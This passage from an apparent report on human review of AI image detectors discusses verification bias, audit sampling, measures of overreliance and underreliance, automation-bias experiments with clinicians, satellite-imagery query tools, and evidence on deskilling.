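Asking about the pixels the software was least certain about was no better than asking at random. Allowing a hundred times as many of these questions raised the result only to 67.9 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the person, because it counts clicks but not the time spent looking for mistakes. It also allowed only a few clicks per image, and other projects have had more success with active learning. Still, the comparison is a good reason to let analysts choose what to correct instead of only answering the software's questions.

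### When analysts review only the flags

An office that learns only from reviewed flags has the same blind spot on a larger scale, because its records omit the targets the detector missed. In the worked example from the section on pre-screening, the detector flagged 517 of 10,000 tiles and found 18 of 20 targets. Suppose the analysts judge every flag correctly and never open the other tiles. Their records then contain 18 targets, all of them flagged, so the hit rate calculated from those records is 100 percent. The detector found only 14 of 20 targets when the office took it to a new region. The true hit rate fell from 90 to 70 percent, but the rate calculated from the records would still be 100 percent, because they would contain only the 14 targets it found.

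Medical statisticians call this partial verification bias. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains that doctors are more likely to order the definitive test after a positive first test, so patients whose disease the first test missed tend to be left out of the calculation.

Retraining on the same records can make the detector worse. Suppose the six targets it missed in the new region all had rusty metal roofs. The reviewed flags supply 14 examples of targets and 998 of false alarms, but none of those targets has a rusty roof. If the software also labels unflagged tiles as empty, the six missed targets enter the training data as examples of empty ground. The next version becomes even less likely to flag such targets, while the recorded hit rate stays at 100 percent.

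### Auditing a random sample

The repair is to check some unflagged images as well, chosen at random. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, work out the method for software that searches health records, and it applies equally to images. Reviewers check everything the software flagged and a random sample of the rest, then scale up what they find in the sample:

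estimated misses = misses in the sample × (unflagged images ÷ images sampled)

estimated hit rate = confirmed flags ÷ (confirmed flags + estimated misses)

In a hypothetical storm, 1,000 of 10,000 buildings are damaged. A detector flags 1,150 buildings, of which 700 are damaged. It misses the other 300 damaged buildings, which are among the 8,850 it doesn't flag. Analysts check every flagged building and a random tenth of the unflagged ones, or 885 buildings, and find 30 damaged buildings in that sample.

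| Method | Calculation | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the flags | 700 ÷ 700 | 100% |
| Add the sample without scaling it up | 700 ÷ 730 | 96% |
| Scale up the sample | 700 ÷ (700 + 300) | 70% |

The office checked every flagged building but only a tenth of the others, so each miss in the sample has to count for ten. Leaving out this weighting, as in the middle row, is an easy mistake because the office did check some unflagged buildings. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated with Tang and colleagues' formulas for sampling error, runs from about 63 to 77 percent, which is narrow enough to be useful.

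The hit rate is much harder to estimate when targets are rare. In the pre-screening example, auditing 1,000 unflagged tiles would take four to ten days and probably find no missed targets, so the formula would again give a hit rate of 100 percent. But at 95 percent confidence, a sample with no misses is compatible with up to 26 missed targets among all 9,483 unflagged tiles. The office could therefore conclude only that the detector finds at least 41 percent of targets.

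Map-makers learn more from a sample by concentrating it where misses are likely. To check a map of tree crops in South America, *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) sampled mapped and unmapped land, and added a separate sample from a buffer zone around the mapped plantations. The analysis must weight each point by its chance of selection, or the heavily sampled buffer zone would distort the result. Sampling the buffer zone works for plantations because an overlooked one often borders one on the map. A lone launcher may be far from anything the detector flagged, so some of the sample should still come from the whole search area.

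The method also assumes that the auditors are right. In the Sandia letter searches, unaided people found 74 percent of the targets. If the auditors spotted only that share of the damaged buildings in the sample, the estimated hit rate would be 76 percent instead of 70. Gelato and colleagues mention an earlier avalanche detector whose apparent false alarms included real avalanches that an expert had overlooked.

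For *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026), volunteers, nearly all school students, rated damage to buildings in images from nine disasters. A single reviewer corrected their labels, and then a committee reviewed them again. The committee still changed 7 percent of the labels on drone images, 14 percent on images from crewed aircraft and 21 percent on satellite images. Some of these changes were probably disagreements over how bad the damage was, and professionals would presumably leave fewer labels to change. Still, relying on a single reviewer to audit satellite images seems unwise.

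### How suggested labels shape the corrections

Corrections are also less independent than they look, because the analyst usually sees the detector's answer before giving her own. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) measured the effect with short texts instead of images. They asked 54 online workers to sort 79 questions from phone customers into 21 categories. One group worked from an alphabetical list. The other two groups saw an AI model's five most likely categories, with bars showing its confidence, and could open the full list.

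| | No AI | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first choice correct | – | 44% | 59% |
| People's labels correct | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Average seconds per text | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| People chose the AI's first choice when it was wrong | – | 11% | 26% |

The suggestions helped people somewhat, though the gain in accuracy was statistically significant only with the weaker model. They saved very little time, partly because anyone who didn't find the right category among the five suggestions had to search a list in an unfamiliar order. Time savings can be larger when each item takes longer. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), labels filled in by AI cut the average time to annotate a video by 23 percent, from 190 to 146 seconds.

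Desmond and colleagues conclude that people did not rely on the AI too much, but the last row of the table makes that doubtful for the stronger model. That model was wrong on 41 percent of the texts, and people gave its wrong answer on about a quarter of those, or 11 percent of all their labels. In total, 22 percent of their labels were wrong, so about half of their mistakes matched the model's. With the weaker model, the share was about 30 percent. Some of these matches would have happened anyway, because a text that misleads a model may also mislead a person, and the researchers don't report how often the unaided group made the same mistakes.

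If an office retrains a detector on labels like these, the detector partly learns its own errors, which a person has approved. The experiment is closest to relabelling, such as deciding whether a flagged vehicle is a T-72 or a T-90. It has little bearing on adding missed targets, because the detector has made no suggestion to copy. The workers also needed no special knowledge, and an experienced analyst may be harder to sway.

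### What to keep in the record

An office has to know how each correction came about before using it for training or auditing. A useful record would include at least the following.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Analyst 14 | Noticing someone who accepts nearly every flag |
| What | Added a launcher at these coordinates; no earlier flag | Retraining, and undoing a mistake |
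| When | Time of the correction and date of the image | Telling a mistake from a change on the ground |
| Why | "Shadow too long for a truck"; probable | Letting a colleague check the reasoning |
| Model version | Version 3.2, score 0.04, threshold 0.6 | Separating old faults from current ones |
| How the image reached her | Flag, random audit or her own search | Giving it the right weight in an estimate |

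Existing tools already store some details of analysts' decisions. *Where are the Whales* (2025) describes a review tool in which experts looking at satellite images choose a class such as whale, ship or debris. For whales, they also record the species and whether the sighting is possible, probable or definite, and they can add comments. The tool shows the date and coordinates beside the image. The software by de Carvalho and colleagues saves every click as a separate entry with its position and class, so someone can later delete a wrong click without affecting the others. It also saves a snapshot of each training round.

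The record should keep the detector's original output next to the correction. If the analyst's new box replaces the old one, the map improves, but nobody can count the detector's errors afterwards. Sporring adds that the log should identify the model version that produced the display the analyst saw. When a detector retrains in the background, the server may already hold a newer version, and an error may be attributed to that version even though it no longer makes it.

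## What overreliance is and how it is measured

Records of which flags an analyst accepted don't show whether she would have reached the same answers without them. If she accepts every flag and checks no other part of the imagery, she adds nothing to what the detector found, however good their joint results are.

Overreliance is following a machine's output, or lack of output, when checking it with one's own judgement was warranted and would have led to a better answer. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring the output when following it would have led to a better answer. Shorter definitions are common; Microsoft's literature review *Overreliance on AI*, for example, describes overreliance as users accepting incorrect AI outputs. Overreliance in this sense is easier to count because counting it requires only the final answer and the truth, but the count includes mistakes that people would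 have made without the AI.

### Trust, deference, complacency and automation bias

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude: expecting the detector to help | An analyst tells her manager that the detector is usually right |
| Justified deference | Following the detector with good reason to think it more accurate than oneself | A trainee accepts its aircraft labels, which have been right far more often than hers |
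| Automation complacency | Monitoring the detector less closely than its error rate calls for | An analyst stops opening unflagged images |
| Automation bias | Letting the detector's output take the place of one's own checking | An analyst sees that a flagged "launcher" has no wheels and reports a launcher anyway |

Overreliance can result from complacency, which affects how much the analyst looks at, or from automation bias, which affects how she interprets what she sees. Sánchez traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research.

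*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. People sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust. An analyst with 500 flags to clear by noon may distrust the detector and still accept most of its labels because she has no time to check them.

### Hard cases

Suppose a trainee would judge 70 of 100 images correctly on her own, but she always follows a detector that gets 90 right. By Microsoft's definition, she overrelies ten times. If her mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, she would have correctly judged about seven of the ten images the detector got wrong, but she doesn't know which seven. If she followed her own judgement whenever the two differed, she would gain those seven correct answers but lose about 27, so her deference is justified. It stops being justified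 if she can tell that an image is risky, for example because the detector often fails on snow, or if a more experienced colleague is free to check it.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* compares the AI's advice with the answer a person would have reached alone (*Reliance Drills*, 2024). A person overrelies on the AI when they follow advice that is worse than their own answer would have been. The trainee overrelies about seven times if each image is judged separately, but not at all if her work is judged as a whole.

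Suppose an AI flags a water tank as a "launcher" and an experienced analyst reviews it. She opens older images, measures the shadow, and wrongly concludes that the object is a launcher. If she would have concluded the same without the flag, this is an ordinary mistake. If the label led her to misread the shadow, it is overreliance, because she would have reached a better answer by checking independently. Nobody can tell which it was from this one image without also having the answer she gave before seeing the flag, or answers from similar analysts who saw no flag.

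An analyst who confirms 20 correct flags without opening the images hasn't overrelied on any of them, since looking would not have improved her answers. But she is complacent and will probably accept the next wrong flag too. Until then her results are perfect, so the office can detect the habit only by watching how she works or testing her with flags it knows are wrong.

### Wrong flags and misleading silence

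An analyst who accepts a wrong flag makes an error of commission. One who overlooks a target because it was not flagged makes an error of omission. People in the Sandia letter searches were more prone to omission.

Research on alarms has separate terms for how people respond, whether or not the response leads to an error. Compliance is acting on an alarm, and reliance on silence is carrying on as if all is well when there is no alarm.

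How much of each is appropriate depends on the detector's threshold. At the lower threshold in the pre-screening example, only 1.3 percent of flagged tiles contained a target, and only one of the 8,484 unflagged tiles did. An analyst should doubt those flags but can mostly rely on the absence of a flag. With a very high threshold, she might be able to accept most flags but would have good reason to search the unflagged tiles.

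### Measuring reliance with a first answer

Suppose an analyst looks at 100 images and records "target" or "no target" for each. She then sees the detector's output and gives a final answer. The detector is right on 80 images, and her first answers are right on 70.

| | Her first answer was right | Her first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 58 | 22 |
| Detector wrong | 12 | 8 |

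On 66 of these images, her first answer was the same as the detector's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred in such cases, because she would probably have given that answer anyway. The other 34 images provide two measures:

overreliance rate = correct first answers changed to wrong after bad advice ÷ all correct first answers followed by bad advice

underreliance rate = wrong first answers kept despite good advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by good advice

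The next table compares three analysts, Ana, Ben and Carla, who gave the same first answers but used the detector differently.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers changed to wrong, out of 12 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong answers kept, out of 22 | 11 | 2 | 20 |
| Overreliance rate | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Underreliance rate | 50% | 9% | 91% |
| Final answers correct | 78 | 78 | 60 |
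| Final answers matching the detector | 80 | 98 | 80 |

Carla has high rates of both, which is possible because they come from different images. She often accepts the AI's answer on images she had judged correctly, and often keeps her own answer on images she had judged incorrectly.

Interpreting these rates requires knowing how accurate the person and the detector each are on their own. The trainee with the better detector would have an overreliance rate of 100 percent, although her deference is justified. Small samples also make the rates imprecise. Ana's 25 percent comes from only 12 images, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 57 percent. Recording a first answer may also make people more attached to it, so they would appear less overreliant and more underreliant than they are in ordinary work.

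Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, used this method with 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 photographs of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", and could move the slider after seeing an AI's rating. The researchers told them the AI was about 80 percent accurate, and had it give the wrong rating for five of the 24 photographs.

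After bad advice from the AI, the dermatologists changed 82 of 569 correct first answers to wrong ones, an overreliance rate of 14 percent. Despite good advice, they kept 1,245 of 1,384 wrong first answers, an underreliance rate of 90 percent. Their accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to 65 percent. Copying the AI every time would have given them 79 percent.

The 90 percent figure probably overstates how often the dermatologists rejected good advice outright, because the researchers scored the middle of the slider as wrong. An undecided dermatologist who moved only slightly towards the correct answer could still count as having kept a wrong one.

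### How simpler measures mislead

Ana and Ben have the same final accuracy, so an office that measured nothing else would treat them alike. But Ben gives the detector's answer on 98 of 100 images, so if the detector gets worse, his results will too. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that medical studies measure clinicians' accuracy much more often than how they used the advice.

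Agreement rates can be the same for analysts who differ in accuracy. Ana and Carla both agree with the detector on 80 images, but Carla gets 18 more wrong. Most of their agreement also didn't come from the detector's influence, because their first answers already matched its output on 66 images.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared how often physicians made the same error as an AI when they saw its suggestions and when they did not. When physicians saw a wrong AI diagnosis, their own first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent). When the AI was wrong but ran in the background, unseen by the physicians, they still made a matching error in 19 of 47 consultations (40 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, so much of the apparent overreliance may have been errors the physicians would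 have made without seeing the AI's suggestions.

Including or excluding coincidental agreement can reverse a result. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, some people saw the AI's advice from the start and others answered first. When the AI was right, those who answered first had already given its answer 89 percent of the time. They agreed with correct advice more than the other group did when these cases were counted, but seemed to agree less when they were left out.

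Trust questionnaires predict how readily people accept advice, but not whether they accept the right advice. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists who reported more trust took more of the good advice and were more easily misled by the bad advice. Trust explained only about 6 percent of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's rating. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations on average but still accepted half of them. A single trust rating also can't show whether an analyst doubts the AI's flags or doubts that it has flagged everything it should.

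### Professionals given wrong advice

In the best-known experiment on professionals, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

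| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that a mammogram was more suspicious than it really was.

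The gap between the columns is not an overreliance rate, because the radiologists saw a suggestion every time and never gave an answer before seeing it. Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column, and some of the mistakes in the second would have happened without a suggestion. The differences between experience levels in the second column are more informative, since all three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right.

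A smaller experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, did record first answers. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with ratings from a real AI, 30 percent of which the researchers had shifted by one category without telling the radiologists. When the radiologists gave their own rating first, they abandoned a correct rating for the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (34 percent). When they saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 cases (36 percent). If some of the radiologists' own first ratings were already wrong, the overreliance rate among the correct ones is above 34 percent.

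That is more than twice the dermatologists' 14 percent, perhaps because a shift of one category is easier to accept than a change from benign to malignant. But there were only six radiologists, so one or two unusually compliant people could account for much of the difference.

Experience may protect people better when they can inspect what the AI has marked. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which were on harmless features of blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated these falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they couldn't see the marks and in 7 of 30 when they could. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the marks. This fits the Sandia finding that wrong output didn't make experts less accurate.

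The most direct evidence on errors of omission comes from *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then read them again six weeks later with a commercial detector. On the 14 mammograms where the detector missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent, or from about ten cancers found to between five and six.

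Some of that fall may have a different cause. On 14 cancer-free mammograms that the detector had falsely marked, the readers raised fewer false alarms with the marks than without them (median specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent). The researchers suggest that readers may dismiss false marks. But if the readers had become more reluctant to report anything in the second round, they would also have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. A group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have helped separate the two explanations.

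The eye-tracking results don't show clearly whether the readers searched less. On the cancers that the detector missed, they made 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, which suggests they looked almost as actively as before. That would point to automation bias more than complacency. But they may also have looked for less time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they typically spent 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

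The percentages in these experiments don't transfer to imagery offices, because the researchers included far more cancers and detector errors than readers would normally see. The pattern of errors is more likely to transfer. Rating a whole mammogram is most like deciding whether to accept or change a detector's label, when the image may give the analyst little evidence either way. Looking for a cancer that the detector didn't mark is more like looking for a launcher that it didn't flag.

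### When people ignore good advice

Underreliance gets less attention than overreliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance. But the largest comparison of the two suggests that underreliance leads to more wrong answers.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, and spotting deepfake videos. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. When people disagreed with the AI, they took its advice in only 34 percent of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong.

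In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong. In about 13, the reverse was true. People lost about 14 correct answers per 100 cases to underreliance and about three to overreliance. In five of the ten datasets, people did not judge the same cases both with and without advice, so the researchers presumably had to estimate some of the first answers.

People were also poor at telling good advice from bad. Their discriminability (d′) was only about 0.4, counting good advice followed as a hit and bad advice followed as a false alarm. Encouraging them to follow the AI more would reduce underreliance but increase overreliance. Berger and colleagues conclude that people don't distinguish good advice from bad well enough and also take too little advice overall.

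Expert trivia players showed the same imbalance on a smaller scale. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) recorded teams' answers before and after they saw suggestions from two AI systems. Teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion (underreliance) in 3.9 percent of opportunities and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7 percent. But when one of the two systems supported a team's wrong first answer, the underreliance rate was 64.5 percent. Trivia is very different from imagery analysis, but something similar could happen in an office that runs two detectors if an analyst wrongly dismisses a shape and only one detector flags it.

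Whether overreliance or underreliance is more common depends partly on the definition. By Microsoft's definition, the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study overrelied in 625 of the 1,115 cases with wrong advice (56 percent), including 543 in which they had been wrong before they saw the advice. If every wrong final answer after correct advice likewise counts as underreliance, the underreliance rate is 30 percent. The order reverses when the rates take first answers into account, with 14 percent for overreliance and 90 percent for underreliance.

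Results also depend on whether researchers divide errors by all trials or only by the trials in which that error was possible. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75 percent of trials. Participants rejected correct advice in about 21 of every 100 trials and accepted wrong advice in about 15, so rejecting correct advice was the more common error. But they rejected only 28 percent of the correct advice and accepted 61 percent of the wrong advice.

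### How false alarms lead to underreliance

People may stop following a system after seeing it make mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians, describes how they dismiss alerts. It also describes studies in which trust fell sharply after errors, even though the systems were still performing as well as expected.

At the higher threshold in the pre-screening example, an analyst receives 517 flags, of which 499 are false. If she rejected every flag without opening it, she would be right 96.5 percent of the time. The flags she does open usually turn out to be false alarms, and nobody tells her when she dismisses a real target, so her experience seems to confirm that the flags aren't worth opening. This is often called the cry-wolf effect.

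Most of these flags are wrong, so an analyst who rejects most of them is not underrelying on the detector. Following a flag from this detector means examining the marked spot carefully. If the analyst does that for half the flags and dismisses the rest at a glance, she will miss about nine of the 18 flagged targets. If she makes no other mistakes, 508 of her 517 decisions (98 percent) will still be right, and an office that tracks only her accuracy will not notice the problem.

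The habit may also continue after the detector improves. If half of a new version's flags are correct, an analyst who has stopped looking properly has little chance of noticing. She may still assume that unflagged tiles are empty, and so overrely on the detector for those tiles while underrelying on its flags.

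## Whether ease of use weakens an analyst's own judgement

An analyst who dismisses flags at a glance may just be short of time. A more worrying possibility is that convenient software gradually makes her a worse analyst. The argument has four premises:

1. An easy system lowers the effort of accepting its output more than the effort of checking it.
2. People under time pressure take whichever course costs less effort.
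3. They therefore form fewer judgements of their own.
4. Over time they lose the skill to form them.

If only the first three are true, an office can fix the problem with a better screen or a shorter queue, but lost skill would be much harder to restore.

### Easy to accept and easy to verify

"Easy to use" can mean four things. Software is easy to operate if an analyst needs little training to run it, and easy to read if she can take in its output quickly. It is easy to accept if she can move the output into her report with little work, and easy to verify if she can quickly check it against the evidence.

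Suppose a screen shows a flagged vehicle above a short report form with fields for type, length and confidence. At first the analyst fills in the form herself, which takes about a minute because she has to measure the vehicle. The office then has the software fill in the form, and it enters "missile launcher, 12 metres, high confidence". She can now file the report with one key press, which takes two seconds and doesn't require her to measure the vehicle. If it is really a seven-metre water lorry, she could easily report it as a launcher.

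Now the office adds a scale bar beside the vehicle and last month's image of the same spot. The analyst can see in about ten seconds that the vehicle is seven metres long and hasn't moved in a month.

An analyst with 300 flags and three hours has 36 seconds for each. If a check takes a minute, she can check 170 flags and has to file the other 130 unchecked. If a new screen cuts the check to ten seconds, she can check and file all 300 in an hour. She can still file a flag without looking, but the new screen removes her best reason for doing so. Ease of use could help or harm her judgement, because a clear display makes both a wrong label and the evidence against it quicker to take in.

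This example is also the best objection to the first premise, because the software's design determines whether accepting a flag becomes easier than checking it. Even a plain box on an image makes a flag easier to check. The premise is more convincing for software that answers in sentences.

### Tools that answer questions about satellite images

On 5 November 2026, the American satellite company Planet launched an app that combines a large language model with more than ten years of its images, according to IT之家's *Planet AI邀你“向地球提问”* (2026). When a user types "Find construction sites in Florida", the software searches the archive and highlights matching places on a map. For longer investigations, Planet describes a research mode that follows sites over time, looks for cleared land, new foundations or heavy equipment, and compiles a report with satellite images. Planet Labs (2025) told the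 US government that it was using vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, to answer questions about its imagery and summarise the results.

Google offers a similar set of tools called Earth AI. Efron and Barrington (2025), in *Google Earth AI*, give "find all flooded roads" as a request that its image models can handle directly. Harder questions go to an agent, software that plans and carries out a series of steps. In their example, a user wants to know which people an approaching storm threatens most. The agent then:

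1. finds the areas where a forecast predicts hurricane-force winds;
2. looks up which counties there have large populations;
3. fetches the official county boundaries;
4. works out where the boundaries and the wind zones overlap;
5. trains a small model to pick out the most vulnerable postal codes;
6. runs an object detector on satellite images of one of those postal codes to find critical infrastructure.

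A mistake in an early step carries through to the final answer. If the agent picks the wrong postal code, the answer will be wrong even if the detector finds every hospital there.

In *Earth AI*, a Google technical paper, Bell, Aides and colleagues (2025) count it as an advantage that non-experts no longer have to download intermediate results and combine them by hand. They expect the tool to serve "anyone who can formulate a well-structured question and assess the resulting response". Assessing the response is harder than formulating the question. A relief manager who has never worked with satellite images can ask about flooded roads but may not be able to tell a flooded road from one in shadow. Bell and colleagues say that the agent shows its reasoning, which should help users who know what each step ought to produce.

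Some of the intended questions go well beyond detection. Planet imagines a coast guard asking which vessels in its waters are acting illegally. Software can find a ship that isn't broadcasting its position, but calling its activity illegal is interpretation, which imagery analysts have so far kept for themselves.

There is little evidence on how often such answers are right. On Google's own set of questions with known answers, its agent scored 0.82, compared with 0.50 for an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro without the specialised tools. The score combines how closely the wording matches a reference answer with how far off the numbers are, so 0.82 doesn't mean 82 percent of the answers were correct. The score also doesn't measure whether a user would notice a wrong answer. Nobody outside the two companies seems to have published a test of either tool, with or without imagery analysts.

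### What a written answer hides

Google Research's *Geospatial Reasoning* describes a crisis manager who asks what fraction of each neighbourhood's buildings a hurricane has damaged. Suppose one neighbourhood has 500 buildings and the software answers "10 percent". The table traces this imaginary case from the image to the written answer.

| Step | What the software does | What an analyst could see on a marked image |
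|---|---|---|
| Choose an image | Takes the latest one, in which cloud hides 100 buildings | The cloud |
| Find the buildings | Outlines 380 of the 400 visible ones | 20 roofs without an outline |
| Judge the damage | Marks 38 as damaged, of which 18 are intact, and overlooks 25 damaged ones | Marks on whole roofs, and holes in unmarked ones |
| Calculate | Divides 38 by 380 | Which buildings went into the figure |
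| Write the answer | "10 percent of buildings are damaged" | – |

Of the 400 visible buildings, 45 are damaged, or 11 percent. The answer of 10 percent is close for the visible area even though nearly half the marks are wrong, because the false alarms and misses largely cancel out. If 30 of the buildings under the cloud are also damaged, the true figure for the neighbourhood is 75 out of 500, or 15 percent. An analyst looking at the marked image would see the cloud straight away, but someone reading only "10 percent" would have to think to ask about it.

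Negative answers are even harder to interpret. An analyst can at least see the ground in an unmarked image, but "No new construction found" could mean that the software searched clear images and found nothing, that it had no recent image, or that it doesn't recognise this type of building.

Including images in a report, as Planet's research mode does, makes the listed sites easier to verify. But if the software chooses those images to illustrate what it found, they won't help anyone notice a site it missed.

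A relief manager responsible for 40 neighbourhoods can't study every roof, and a percentage may be what she needs. Linking each figure to the marked image behind it would keep the answer short and make it easier to check.

### What workers report about effort

The best-known evidence on the first three premises is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. The 319 participants, who all used generative AI at work at least once a week, described real tasks. For each of 936 examples, they said whether they had thought critically and whether AI had changed how much effort six mental activities took.

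| Activity | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 4% |
| Understanding and organising ideas | 79% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 16% |

These percentages leave out examples where the activity wasn't relevant. Checking was the activity least likely to become easier, and it was about three times as likely as the others to become harder. This fits the premise that software makes output easier to obtain and accept without making it equally easy to check. But these are participants' impressions of their own effort. Lee and colleagues point out that a participant who reported less effort may have thought just as much with better support, handed the thinking to the AI, thought less overall, or confused critical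 thinking with effort in general.

Of the 319 participants, 44 said that a lack of time kept them from thinking critically. One was a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing their job. But 116 participants said they thought critically to avoid bad outcomes, such as faulty code or conflict with a colleague. This is the best objection to the second premise, because people will often make the extra effort when a mistake would be serious. An analyst whose report could lead to a missile strike has a stronger reason to check than someone writing a social media post. It is less clear that the analyst would stay as motivated while working through a queue of 300 flags, most of them false, where any one flag is unlikely to matter.

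Participants said they had thought critically in 59 percent of the examples. With the other measured factors held constant, the odds of critical thinking roughly halved for each extra point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale. One extra point would lower a 60 percent share to about 43 percent. Participants reported more critical thinking when they were more confident in their own ability.

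The survey can't establish that trusting the AI makes people think less. People may trust AI most with simple tasks that need little thought, and 55 participants said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial. Lee and colleagues also didn't ask how often people think critically in similar tasks without AI, so the survey can't show whether 59 percent is low.

A deeper objection to the third premise is that accepting an answer can itself be a judgement. Lee and colleagues note that someone who uses AI output unedited may have thought carefully about it first. They describe a shift from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing a task to overseeing it. An analyst who accepts or rejects 300 flags in a morning makes more judgements than one who spends the morning searching a few tiles. But the first analyst no longer decides where to look or what deserves attention,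 and she needs those judgements to catch what the detector misses.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The fourth premise is an old worry, which Lee and colleagues trace to Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation". Machines take over the routine cases and leave the exceptions to people, who no longer get the routine practice that would prepare them for the exceptions.

Endoscopists provide the closest evidence. They search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on their screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction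 with those done without it in the three months after.

The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In unaided examinations, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

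This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics see more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Osmani suggests that fatigue or lack of time could explain the fall. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

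In the second period, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations. This was also below the unaided rate before the software was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The result is puzzling because a randomised trial had found that the same software raised detection by about a fifth. Perhaps the endoscopists had become less careful both with and without AI, or perhaps that winter's patients had fewer adenomas. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

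The best evidence against the fourth premise is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

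| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 therefore looks unlikely in that group, but a smaller loss is possible.

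The Norwegian results don't rule out the premise, though. The experienced endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced ones did benefit, but they were still learning. Their last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and the extra practice could have made up for any loss of skill.

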